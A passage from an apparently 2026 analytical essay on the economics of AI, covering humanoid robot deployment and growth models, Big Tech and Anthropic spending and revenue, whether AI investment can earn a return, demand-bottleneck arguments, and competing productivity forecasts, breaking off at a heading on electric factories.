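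Most humanoids don't yet do ordinary jobs. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) finds that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or data collection. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a rival firm's count that puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%. The counts may differ because a robot that performs in a theme park is arguably in commercial use. In December Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept.

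The factory records are short, and most come from the companies involved:

| Where | What the robots did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of car parts | 15 humanoids loaded and moved parts for a year | 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, with over 98% success |
| BMW, South Carolina | One Figure robot loaded metal sheets for 11 months | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours |
| Siemens, Germany | One humanoid moved containers for a test of over 8 hours | About 60 containers an hour, with over 90% of tasks completed |

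The Siemens figures come from Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026). At ZhaoFeng's 98% success rate, a robot that loads a part every 35 to 40 seconds will fail about twice an hour. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, as the number of parts suggests, each worked only about 67 hours in a year.

Demonstrations look better. In May 2026, three Figure robots ran for over 24 hours and sorted more than 28,000 packages, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*. That is about one every three seconds, but the packages were small and the task never changed.

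The Chinese manufacturer UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30–50% as productive as a person and aims for 80% by 2027, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. A complete humanoid system for a factory costs roughly $100,000 to $230,000, based on prices in Centrum.cz. A $150,000 system that works 20 hours a day at 40% of a person's pace, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would save $12 an hour. It would pay for itself in about 21 months if it lasted that long and needed no repairs or supervision. Nobody has published evidence that a humanoid on an assembly line has paid for itself.

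### Moravec's paradox and physical bottlenecks

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines can do some things that are hard for people, such as mathematics, relatively easily, but struggle with things any toddler can do, such as picking up a toy. The usual explanation is that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the ability to do algebra had little time to evolve. People therefore don't notice how much computation it takes to pick up a cup. The pattern still holds. In November 2026 AI proved that VP ≠ VNP, but humanoid robots still took more than twice as long as a person to load a car part.

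Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds the paradox into a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. The amount of work done on a task is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is hours of human work, *Q* is the compute spent on the task, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. Moravec's paradox means that *α* is much higher for physical tasks. Suppose output can't grow without a certain physical task. Whether people must keep doing it depends on how much compute there is:

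- If compute can never exceed some maximum, people stay necessary when *α* × *L* is above that maximum, where *L* is the human work the task would otherwise take.
- If compute grows without limit, people stay necessary only when *α* is infinite, so that no amount of compute can replace them.

An infinite *α* is hard to believe for lifting or sewing, since the human brain controls both using about 20 watts. It is more plausible for work that customers want a person to do, such as performing at a live concert.

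Bara gives an example in which machines take over physical work after 92 years, but it uses 10^22 operations a *year* for the world's AI compute, while his introduction gives about 10^22 a *second*. Correcting the unit cuts the 92 years to about six. The example also covers only about 500,000 workers, and a larger workforce would make the date later. The table still uses his estimate that an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations.

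| Physical workers to replace | Years if compute grows 22% a year, as Bara assumes | Years if it grows 2.5-fold a year, like recent chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 60 million, about the number in the United States | 30 | 6.5 |
| 1 billion | 44 | 10 |

These dates depend heavily on *α*. Bara's figure amounts to about 280 H100 chips per worker replaced, far more than any robot now on sale uses, so the true number may be much lower. The model also leaves out the need to build the robots' bodies.

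In Bara's model, the economy grows quickly even if physical work can never be automated. If physical work has half the weight in production, growth is half the growth of compute plus half the growth of physical labour and its productivity. At his rates of 20% for compute (a continuous rate, equal to 22% a year) and 1% for physical productivity, the economy grows by 10.5% a year, and workers keep half of all income. Growth is this high because Bara sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at 1. If it were 0.5, unlimited cognitive work could at most double output until physical work improved too.

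### Robots that build robots

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research group Forethought describe an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines with less and less human help. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then robots and automated factories to reproduce themselves, and finally machines to build things atom by atom.

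The first phase does not require robots, because a worker with a camera and an earpiece could repair an unfamiliar machine if an AI explained each step. This would make skilled work much less scarce, but the number of workers would still limit output, so growth could continue only if robots added to the supply of physical labor.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, so a machine with a good enough controller can do skilled work. This is a strong argument that robot bodies are not the main obstacle, although Teslarati reports that the hands are still the hardest part of Tesla's Optimus robot to design. The argument is weaker on whether AI could control those bodies, because Moravec's paradox gives a reason to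 expect that AI will master most office work well before it can control a hand.

If AI can control robots, money will probably not be the limit. Binder's robot costs $30,000, replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, and runs around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If owners spent all the savings on more robots, the number of robots would double in about 70% of the payback time, which is a month for Binder's robot and 14 months for the $150,000 system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise concludes that a doubling time of months is plausible even without outside investors.

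Robots also need steel, electricity and factories, so the rest of industry has to grow with them. Binder uses official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output. But the first doubling would take several years, since there are few robots to start with.

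Binder's estimate assumes 2017 technology, so better methods could make growth faster. But it also assumes full automation of industry, which is the point in dispute. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week. Nothing in Binder's tables supports doubling times that short. Growth that fast would probably require the third phase, for which no industrial technology exists.

Costly data might not stop the process either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn new tasks from data the economy produces as it runs. Each extra piece of data helps less than the one before, but growth still becomes explosive because a larger economy produces more data and old data doesn't wear out. For example, if a 1% rise in output makes capital 0.1% more productive, doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2.16, and growth keeps speeding up. As with other models of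 this kind, the result holds only if nothing else runs short.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) adds that robots could come to build most new robots and still stop multiplying if shortages grew along with their numbers. Ordinary industry now builds nearly all robots.

### From 70,000 robots to 60 million

Counterpoint expects companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, which would bring the world total to about 70,000. A robot that works 20 hours a day at 40% of a person's pace does as much as one worker in an eight-hour shift, so matching all the Americans in physical jobs would take about 60 million robots. That is 857 times the 2026 total, or 9.7 doublings.

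| Doubling time | Robots at the end of 2030 | Yearly production rate by then | Date of 60 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 million | 25 million | Late 2031 |
| 9 months | 2.8 million | 2.6 million | Spring 2034 |
| 12 months | 1.1 million | 780,000 | Autumn 2036 |
| 24 months | 280,000 | 97,000 | Mid-2046 |

Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, but Denain and Rivière consider this trend unreliable because it started from so few robots. They estimate how many humanoids manufacturers could make per year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million seems clearly achievable, which matches the nine-month row. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

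Denain and Rivière find that the tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The analysis mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which could shorten these times after the first few waves of production.

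The table also assumes that every robot does useful work. If only the 18% that go to factories and warehouses do useful work, the starting stock is about 12,600, and reaching 60 million takes two and a half more doublings. That adds 15 months to the fastest path and five years to the slowest.

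## Who pays for AI, and whether the investment earns a return

Companies will build data centres, chips and robots only if they expect to make money from them. Critics doubt that these investments will pay off, for two reasons that people often conflate. The financial objection is that AI companies won't earn enough to cover what they and their suppliers spend. The macroeconomic objection is that workers replaced by machines will lose the wages they would have spent on what the machines produce. Revenue is most likely to fall short if AI disappoints, while wages would collapse only if AI worked so well that employers could do without most of their staff.

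### What the builders spend

In February 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast about $650 billion of capital spending for the year. Day and Bang (2026), in *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*, compared this with the $180 billion planned by 21 other large American companies combined, including the biggest carmakers and railways, Exxon Mobil and Walmart. The four have since raised their plans, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the likely total at $740 billion. Some of that pays for ordinary computing and Amazon's warehouses, but most goes on chips and data centres.

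Until recently the four could easily pay for this out of their own earnings. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish article on their accounts, gives these figures:

| January to September | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $401.7 billion | $257.4 billion | $144.3 billion |
| 2026 | $498.0 billion | $496.7 billion | $1.3 billion |

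The latest quarter was worse. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle to the group and finds that the five companies spent $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest builders will spend $1,163 billion in 2027 and run a cash deficit of about $163 billion.

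Revenue from AI is harder to count, because the companies building AI report it together with their other revenue. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the third quarter, about $13 billion (39%) more than a year before. Amazon spent $75.8 billion on capital projects in the same quarter. Finance.ua reports that Google's managers admit AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links do.

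Adding up the companies' revenues would also count some money twice. When Anthropic rents computers from Google, a customer's payment appears first as Anthropic's revenue and then as Google's. Some revenue comes from investors rather than customers. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes "circular financing", in which a chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI lab and the lab commits to buying chips or computing power. The investor's money then comes back to it as revenue, but the industry as a whole can recover its costs only from what customers outside it pay.

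### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows how fast those payments can grow. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. The nine-month total was $33.24 billion, which leaves $4.72 billion for the first quarter. Revenue therefore rose by 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

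Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so it bought $5 billion of computing capacity at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, without which it would have made a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss for the first nine months of the year was about $104 billion, but most of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar liabilities.

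Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, and the company held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, the commitments run until 2045, and compute and infrastructure cost the company $10 billion in the third quarter, or 59% of revenue.

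If compute keeps taking 59% of revenue, the $70 billion due next year requires revenue of 70 / 0.59, or about $119 billion. Anthropic would just reach that if quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion, as it did in the third quarter:

22.4 + 27.8 + 33.2 + 38.6 = $122 billion

If revenue instead stayed at $17 billion a quarter, the year's total of $68 billion would not even cover the compute bill, and the company would have to use its savings.

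By the same method, the full $895 billion requires about $1.5 trillion of revenue. Spread evenly until 2045, that is $80 billion a year, 18% above Anthropic's current revenue pace. If most of the bills are due within five years, it is about $300 billion a year, or 4.5 times the current pace. Without the payment dates, the total is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. Asianet Newsable notes that nobody outside the company knows how much of it comes from developers who use Claude's answers to train competing models, which Anthropic is trying to stop. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects one or two profitable quarters and then more losses.

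### How much revenue would be enough

The yearly revenue that recovers an investment is

*R* = (*I* / *m*) × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

where *I* is the outlay, *n* is the number of years the hardware keeps earning, *r* is the return investors require, and *m* is the share of customers' payments that remains for hardware and buildings after all other costs. The table takes the four companies' $740 billion for 2026 and a return of 10%.

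| Hardware earns for | *m* = 30% | *m* = 50% | *m* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $992 billion | $595 billion | $425 billion |
| 5 years | $651 billion | $390 billion | $279 billion |
| 8 years | $462 billion | $277 billion | $198 billion |

Anthropic's accounts point to the middle column. Anthropic spends 59 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, and electricity makes up 10–15% of the cost of a data centre, so about 50 cents is left for hardware and buildings. With a five-year lifetime, one year's construction needs $390 billion of revenue every year until 2031. That is almost six times Anthropic's current annualised revenue, although Anthropic is one of several companies selling AI.

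The table optimistically assumes that each chip earns the same amount every year. A dollar buys about 40% more computing each year, so old chips must compete with newer ones that do the same work for less money. If the price of a chip's work falls at the corresponding rate of 29% a year, the chips in the middle case must earn $645 billion in the first year.

Spending in later years needs revenue of its own. If the builders spent $740 billion every year, five years' worth of hardware would be in use at once, and customers would have to pay about $1.95 trillion a year, roughly 1.6% of world output. In Anthropic's "modest" scenario, in which AI matters about as much as the internet did, AI also raises American output by 1.6% by 2030. If the whole world gained that much, AI companies would have to capture the entire gain to break even. In the "substantial" scenario the gain is 8.3%, and they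 would need about a fifth of it. (They could earn more than the gain if some of their revenue came out of other people's income, as when an employer pays for AI instead of a worker who then stays unemployed.) Investors who support spending at this pace are therefore betting that AI will matter a good deal more than the internet.

### Cheaper models and software

Dettmers names three developments that could quickly make AI infrastructure less valuable. Small developers might match the large labs through better research, and in December 2025 he thought the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai were close to doing so. Free software might let anyone run a large open model as cheaply as OpenAI does, which is currently possible only with a great many users. Buyers might also switch to other chips, such as Huawei's.

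These developments would hurt different companies. Good open models would force the labs to cut prices, which is dangerous for a company with $895 billion of commitments. People would still need chips to run those models, though. A shift to Huawei chips would hurt the owners of Nvidia chips even if total demand kept growing.

More efficient software could raise or lower what a chip earns. Suppose it lets each chip do twice as much work. If use rises by 2% for every 1% cut in price, the owner can sell all the extra work by cutting the price 29%, and the chip earns 41% more. If use rises by only 0.5%, the price has to fall by 75%, and the chip earns half as much. Demand in 2026 looks more like the first case, since training methods improved greatly and Anthropic still ran out of capacity. Dettmers himself calls the current build-out reasonable because use is growing, but thinks its finances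 are precarious.

### Why rivals may spend too much

Even a very profitable industry can overspend if its companies are racing one another. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions.

In a textbook contest, five companies compete for a prize worth $1 trillion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each does best by spending $160 billion, so together they spend $800 billion. If they had all spent a tenth as much, one of them would still have won the same prize. If the prize turns out to be worth half what they expected, together they lose $300 billion.

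Real spending also builds useful capacity, so less of it is wasted. According to PwC's summary of *The AI investment race*, investment exceeds the socially efficient level by around 50% under a conservative baseline, which would make about a third of the money excess. The paper also finds that a larger boom leads to a deeper bust, and that debt and circular financing make a bust more likely.

### When workers are also the customers

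The macroeconomic objection assumes that AI succeeds. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that automation could raise investment's share of output so far that it starves AI innovation of customers. The opening chapter of the BIS annual report, *Progress and peril* (2026), explains the mechanism:

1. AI takes over a growing share of tasks, and income moves from workers to the owners of capital.
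2. Owners spend less of each dollar on goods and services than workers do, and invest more of it in AI.
3. Companies will pay to automate another task only if they expect future sales to cover the cost.
4. As the consumer market shrinks relative to what the economy can produce, automating the next task stops being profitable.
5. Productivity stalls, even though the technology could go further.

The model produces four outcomes, depending on its assumptions:

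| Outcome | Growth | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Stays about the same |
| Bounded boost | Rises by a fixed amount | Falls less than in a demand bottleneck, if at all |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls, but not as far as with transformative AI |

The outcome depends largely on how much the profits from innovation rely on consumer spending, which the BIS says is uncertain. It also depends on how quickly competition erodes AI companies' margins and how soon their products become obsolete.

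A smaller share of income spent on consumption doesn't have to mean a smaller market. Alex Imas uses illustrative figures in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, where workers spend 90% of each extra dollar and owners spend 20%. If those figures apply to all income, consumption's share of output is

0.9 × workers' share + 0.2 × owners' share

When workers receive 60% of income, consumption comes to 62% of output. In Anthropic's "extreme" scenario, workers' share falls to about 45% and consumption's share to 51.5%, but output is 32% higher than without AI, so consumption is about 10% higher. If workers' share fell to 5%, output would have to be 2.6 times as large as without AI to keep consumption level. The objection therefore holds only if wages fall much faster, relative to output, than they do even in Anthropic's most dramatic scenario.

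Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) point out in *The AI Layoff Trap* that companies would have little reason to limit automation voluntarily. If a worker earns $50,000 and spends $45,000 of it evenly across 100 firms, an employer who replaces her with $45,000 worth of AI saves $5,000 and loses only $450 in sales. If all 100 firms each replace one such worker, each saves $5,000 but loses $45,000 in sales. Business Standard reports in *An AI-driven efficient economy could also end up eliminating all demand* that Falk and Tsoukalas consider a basic income, taxes on capital income and worker shareholding inadequate, and favour a tax on automation. Unlike a basic income, such a tax would change each employer's incentive to automate.

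The example leaves out where the $45,000 paid for AI goes. That money becomes income for chipmakers, power companies and their shareholders, and sales fall only to the extent that these recipients don't spend it.

### Who else could buy the output

When a business charges its customers less, they keep the difference. Capital Economics gives the example of insurers and travel agencies. If AI makes these businesses unnecessary, their owners and staff will have less to spend, but their former customers will have more.

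Business investment also creates demand. When owners save more, interest rates normally fall until businesses borrow the money and spend it on equipment. Imas doubts that this could fully replace the spending lost when wages fall. In his example, workers' share of income falls to 5%, and investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to fill the gap. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that, output drops from 100 to about 37, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

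Forecasts of explosive growth often assume an investment rate of around 50%, which is very high. If a robot paid for itself within months, owners would have good reason to invest most of their income in more robots, and robot factories would buy steel, chips and electricity from one another. Economists disagree about how long this could go on. In the BIS account of a bottleneck, investors expect too few consumers for what the new machines will make. The bottleneck disappears if they would keep investing anyway, for instance to fund research or settle space.

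Owners may also come to want new things. Imas notes that earlier generations did not foresee air conditioning or video games, and that rich people might spend heavily on living longer.

Governments can give money to people who would spend it. With Imas's figures, each dollar moved from owners to workers adds 70 cents of consumption. In the extreme scenario, compensating cognitive workers would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, which would raise consumption from 51.5% to about 58% of output. Imas prefers a public fund that owns shares and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does with its oil money. Governments would have to act before the losses became severe, and nothing in the economics guarantees that they will.

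He concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, but that weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. For the economy to shrink, almost all labour income would have to vanish, owners would have to want little more than they have, investment would have to fail and governments would have to do nothing. Much milder conditions could still keep growth below 10%, as he and Moll argue.

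### What the extra output would be for

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that most studies of AI and growth leave out the buyer's side, because they estimate how much AI could raise productivity but rarely address what the higher productivity will be for. In her view, economic value comes from meeting people's needs, and growth comes from solving problems they still have.

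Her evidence comes from earlier inventions. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second, but they didn't buy thousands of times as much light for each room. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP and printing about 0.5%. Coyle calls such technologies both fundamental and unimportant, because the economy couldn't do without them but they no longer drive its growth. She expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, while spending moves towards human relationships, trust and handmade things.

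This is a good argument against the idea that ever-cheaper AI will sustain growth indefinitely, but a weaker one against a large change over a decade or two. Electricity is a small share of GDP because it became cheap, yet the factories and appliances that use it transformed the economy. Coyle also accepts that AI's potential for discovery is immense. People would pay a great deal to solve many problems, such as dementia and expensive housing, so the practical question is how many of those AI can help with.

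Her comparison is also useful for investors. To support $740 billion of construction a year, customers would have to pay AI companies about 1.6% of world output, which is close to the share of British output that comes from electricity generation. An AI industry of that size is plausible, but it would have to reach in a few years a share of the economy that electricity took decades to reach, without prices falling so fast that revenue shrank.

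### From bubble to "no transformation"

Some critics conclude from the financial objection that AI won't change much. The BIS compares the boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, the enthusiasm for electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Each began with a genuine breakthrough, attracted more investment than commercial returns could justify, and ended in a recession.

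None of those crashes stopped the technology. Investors can be right about a technology but wrong about who will profit from it, or when. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the network grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,000. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78% between 2000 and 2002, but the number of internet users more than doubled between 2000 and 2005, to about a billion. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% in that crash, and the company now plans to spend about $220 billion in a single year.

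These cases refute the claim that a bubble rules out transformation, but they don't show that a bubble predicts it, because historians of technology remember the booms that left something of lasting use. Shares in 3D-printing companies also soared and collapsed in the 2010s, and the predicted printer in every home never arrived. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence for or against transformative AI.

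Railways also lasted longer than chips will. Track laid in 1846 could carry trains for decades, under new owners who had bought it cheaply. If a dollar keeps buying 40% more computing each year, a five-year-old chip is worth less than a fifth of its original price. An AI crash would leave behind power connections, buildings, trained models and better methods, but much of the hardware would soon be out of date.

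In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm (2026) makes a better argument for a disappointing future. In April 2026 he listed four signs that the bubble had peaked: cash shortages at important AI companies, a growing price war, strain in private lending, and rising energy costs and interest rates. He added that the boom would fail even without them, because AI's effect on productivity would be disappointing. Only the claim about productivity rules out a transformation, and it needs its own evidence. The record since April is mixed. The largest builders now spend more cash than they earn, as Storm would expect, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since the first quarter and the company is not short of money.

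### When a crash would slow AI

A loss of outside funding alone might not slow the largest builders much. If Bank of America's estimate for 2027 is right, they could pay for about $1 trillion of construction with their own cash. A complete freeze in lending would cut their spending by 14% but leave it well above the 2026 level.

The big builders might still choose to spend less. PYMNTS reports that in Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of them to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending. AI labs have less choice, because they have large commitments and no other business to support them. If a lab failed, its suppliers would lose revenue they had counted on, and circular financing would spread the losses.

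The worst case is a crash that begins with customers cutting their AI spending, because the builders would then lose both their own cash and their access to loans. That wasn't happening in the summer of 2026. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets, though a general recession could change their minds. The BIS warns that losses on AI could also make credit scarce for companies unrelated to it, because funds that lend directly to smaller businesses have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios.

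Even a severe fall in chip sales would at first only slow the growth of computing capacity, not reverse it. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, one year's purchases make up about 60% of the capacity in use at the end of that year. If sales then stayed flat, capacity would rise by 60% over the next year instead of 150%, and if sales halved, it would rise by 30%. The next 2.5-fold increase in capacity would take two and a half years with flat sales and five years with halved sales, instead of one year with continued growth.

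If manufacturers cancelled new chip plants during a crash, the delay would be longer. Plants are slow to build, so the shortage would appear several years later, when buyers had returned.

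## How fast AI is put to use, and how much it raises productivity

AI companies can recover their spending only if their customers gain at least that much from using the models. Forecasts of that gain differ tenfold, even between economists who use the same formula.

### The formula behind the low forecasts

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on single tasks to the productivity of a whole economy. If bookkeeping accounts for 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1% fewer resources. Adding up all the tasks that AI makes cheaper gives

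gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu, who first circulated the paper in 2024, splits each of the two into parts:

- As noted earlier, he expects companies to use AI profitably for 4.6% of all tasks, weighted by their share of GDP (20% that it could affect × 23% of those where it pays).
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour accounts for 53.5% of their total cost. That makes an average saving of 14.4%.

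Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The trials behind the 27% covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, and he expects smaller savings where the right answer depends on context. Allowing for this lowers his ten-year forecast to less than 0.53%.

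Acemoglu's forecast is low because he expects companies to use AI for few tasks and to save a modest amount on each. Weak links have almost nothing to do with it. With gains this small, raising the elasticity of substitution between tasks from 0.5 to 2 raises the forecast only from about 0.7% to 0.8%.

### Ten times as much from the same formula

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into this formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The last column shows what happens to Acemoglu's forecast if only one of his inputs changes.

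| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those where it pays | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Ten-year gain with all four | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply.

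Acemoglu's 20% exposure figure comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who looked for tasks a language model could speed up significantly. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, which starts from the abilities that jobs require and puts American exposure at 60%. They admit that this isn't a share of GDP, but assume that the share would be similar. This assumption is generous because Pizzinelli and colleagues counted workers in highly exposed occupations, who may still spend half the day on things AI can't do. With exposure at 20%, Aghion and Bunel's forecast would be 2.3% over ten years.

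The 23% figure comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated the share of visual tasks that a computer could do more cheaply than a person at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel's stronger objection is that this share will rise as computing gets cheaper. About half of the tasks become worth automating within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fall by 50% a year.

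For the saving per task, Acemoglu averages the results of a writing trial (40%) and a customer service trial (14%). Aghion and Bunel add a programming trial (56%) that Acemoglu considered too narrow. For customer service they use 25%, the gain after workers had used the tool for a few months. Depending on which studies they rely on, the same formula gives 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

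### Which inputs have aged

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, updated in November 2026, compares both forecasts with Anthropic's three scenarios. The "modest" scenario has nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast but reaches them in six years instead of ten, so the yearly gain is 0.12 percentage points. In the "extreme" scenario, the yearly gain is 2.1 points, about 30 times Acemoglu's figure. These rates apply only to the forecast period because they spread a one-time rise in the level of productivity over those years. A new forecast would need new inputs.

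The estimate of exposure is probably the most out of date. Eloundou and colleagues were judging the language models of early 2023, which could complete only far shorter tasks than today's models can. The 23% figure also looks out of date, because the price of computing has lately fallen by about 29% a year, faster than Aghion and Bunel assumed. Companies also no longer have to build a system for each task, because they can subscribe to a general model.

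The change in the saving per task is less clear. The customer service trial used a tool built on GPT-3, and newer models should save more. But researchers tend to run trials on work where they expect AI to help, and the next tasks companies give it may suit it less. Labour's share of costs has hardly changed, though it would fall if AI replaced many workers.

### New products and faster research

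*The simple macroeconomics of AI* lists four ways AI could raise productivity, and *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses each in turn. Acemoglu's estimate includes two of them, AI taking over tasks from people and AI helping people do the tasks they keep. It leaves out the other two, which are improvements to work that machines already do, and new products and kinds of work.

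New products may add a good deal to AI's productivity gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that the executives' reported productivity gains came mainly through innovation and higher demand. A formula that counts only cost savings would leave out much of this gain. Acemoglu replies that some new products, such as software for manipulating people online, will be harmful and can raise GDP while making people worse off.

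The formula also requires a fixed saving per task, but the savings from automation tend to grow. Jones and Tonetti found that in past automation, machines improved three percentage points a year faster than workers. If that gap continues, a newly automated task costs about 26% less after ten years, close to Acemoglu's 27%, and 45% less after 20 years.

Faster research could add more than any of this, but Aghion and Bunel leave it out of their estimate of 0.68 points, so they regard the estimate as a lower bound in that respect. They also say it could be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out newcomers who would otherwise spread its benefits.

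### The diffusion argument

All these forecasts assume that companies adopt AI wherever it is profitable. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that even an amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. They separate *invention* (new AI methods), *innovation* (products that use them), *adoption* (one person's or company's decision to use a product) and *diffusion* (the wider process by which use spreads through society). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

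1. A new method affects the economy only once companies have built it into products and people use them.
2. To get most of the benefit, organisations have to change how they work, and sometimes laws and social norms have to change too.
3. People and organisations change slowly, however good the technology is.
4. Where mistakes are dangerous, testing and regulation slow adoption further.
5. Large economic effects will therefore take decades.

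Good evidence supports the fourth step. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still run on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One exception was a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

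For ordinary work, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, and in total it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, productivity rises by

0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125% to 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows invention. He argues that AI has already learned from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as driverless cars did over decades on the road. That would weaken the usual reply that better models will overcome any reluctance to use them, because models would have to be used before they could improve in some ways.

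Critics mostly dispute the argument's third step. The figure of "decades" in the conclusion comes largely from the history of earlier technologies, above all electricity.

### Electric factories

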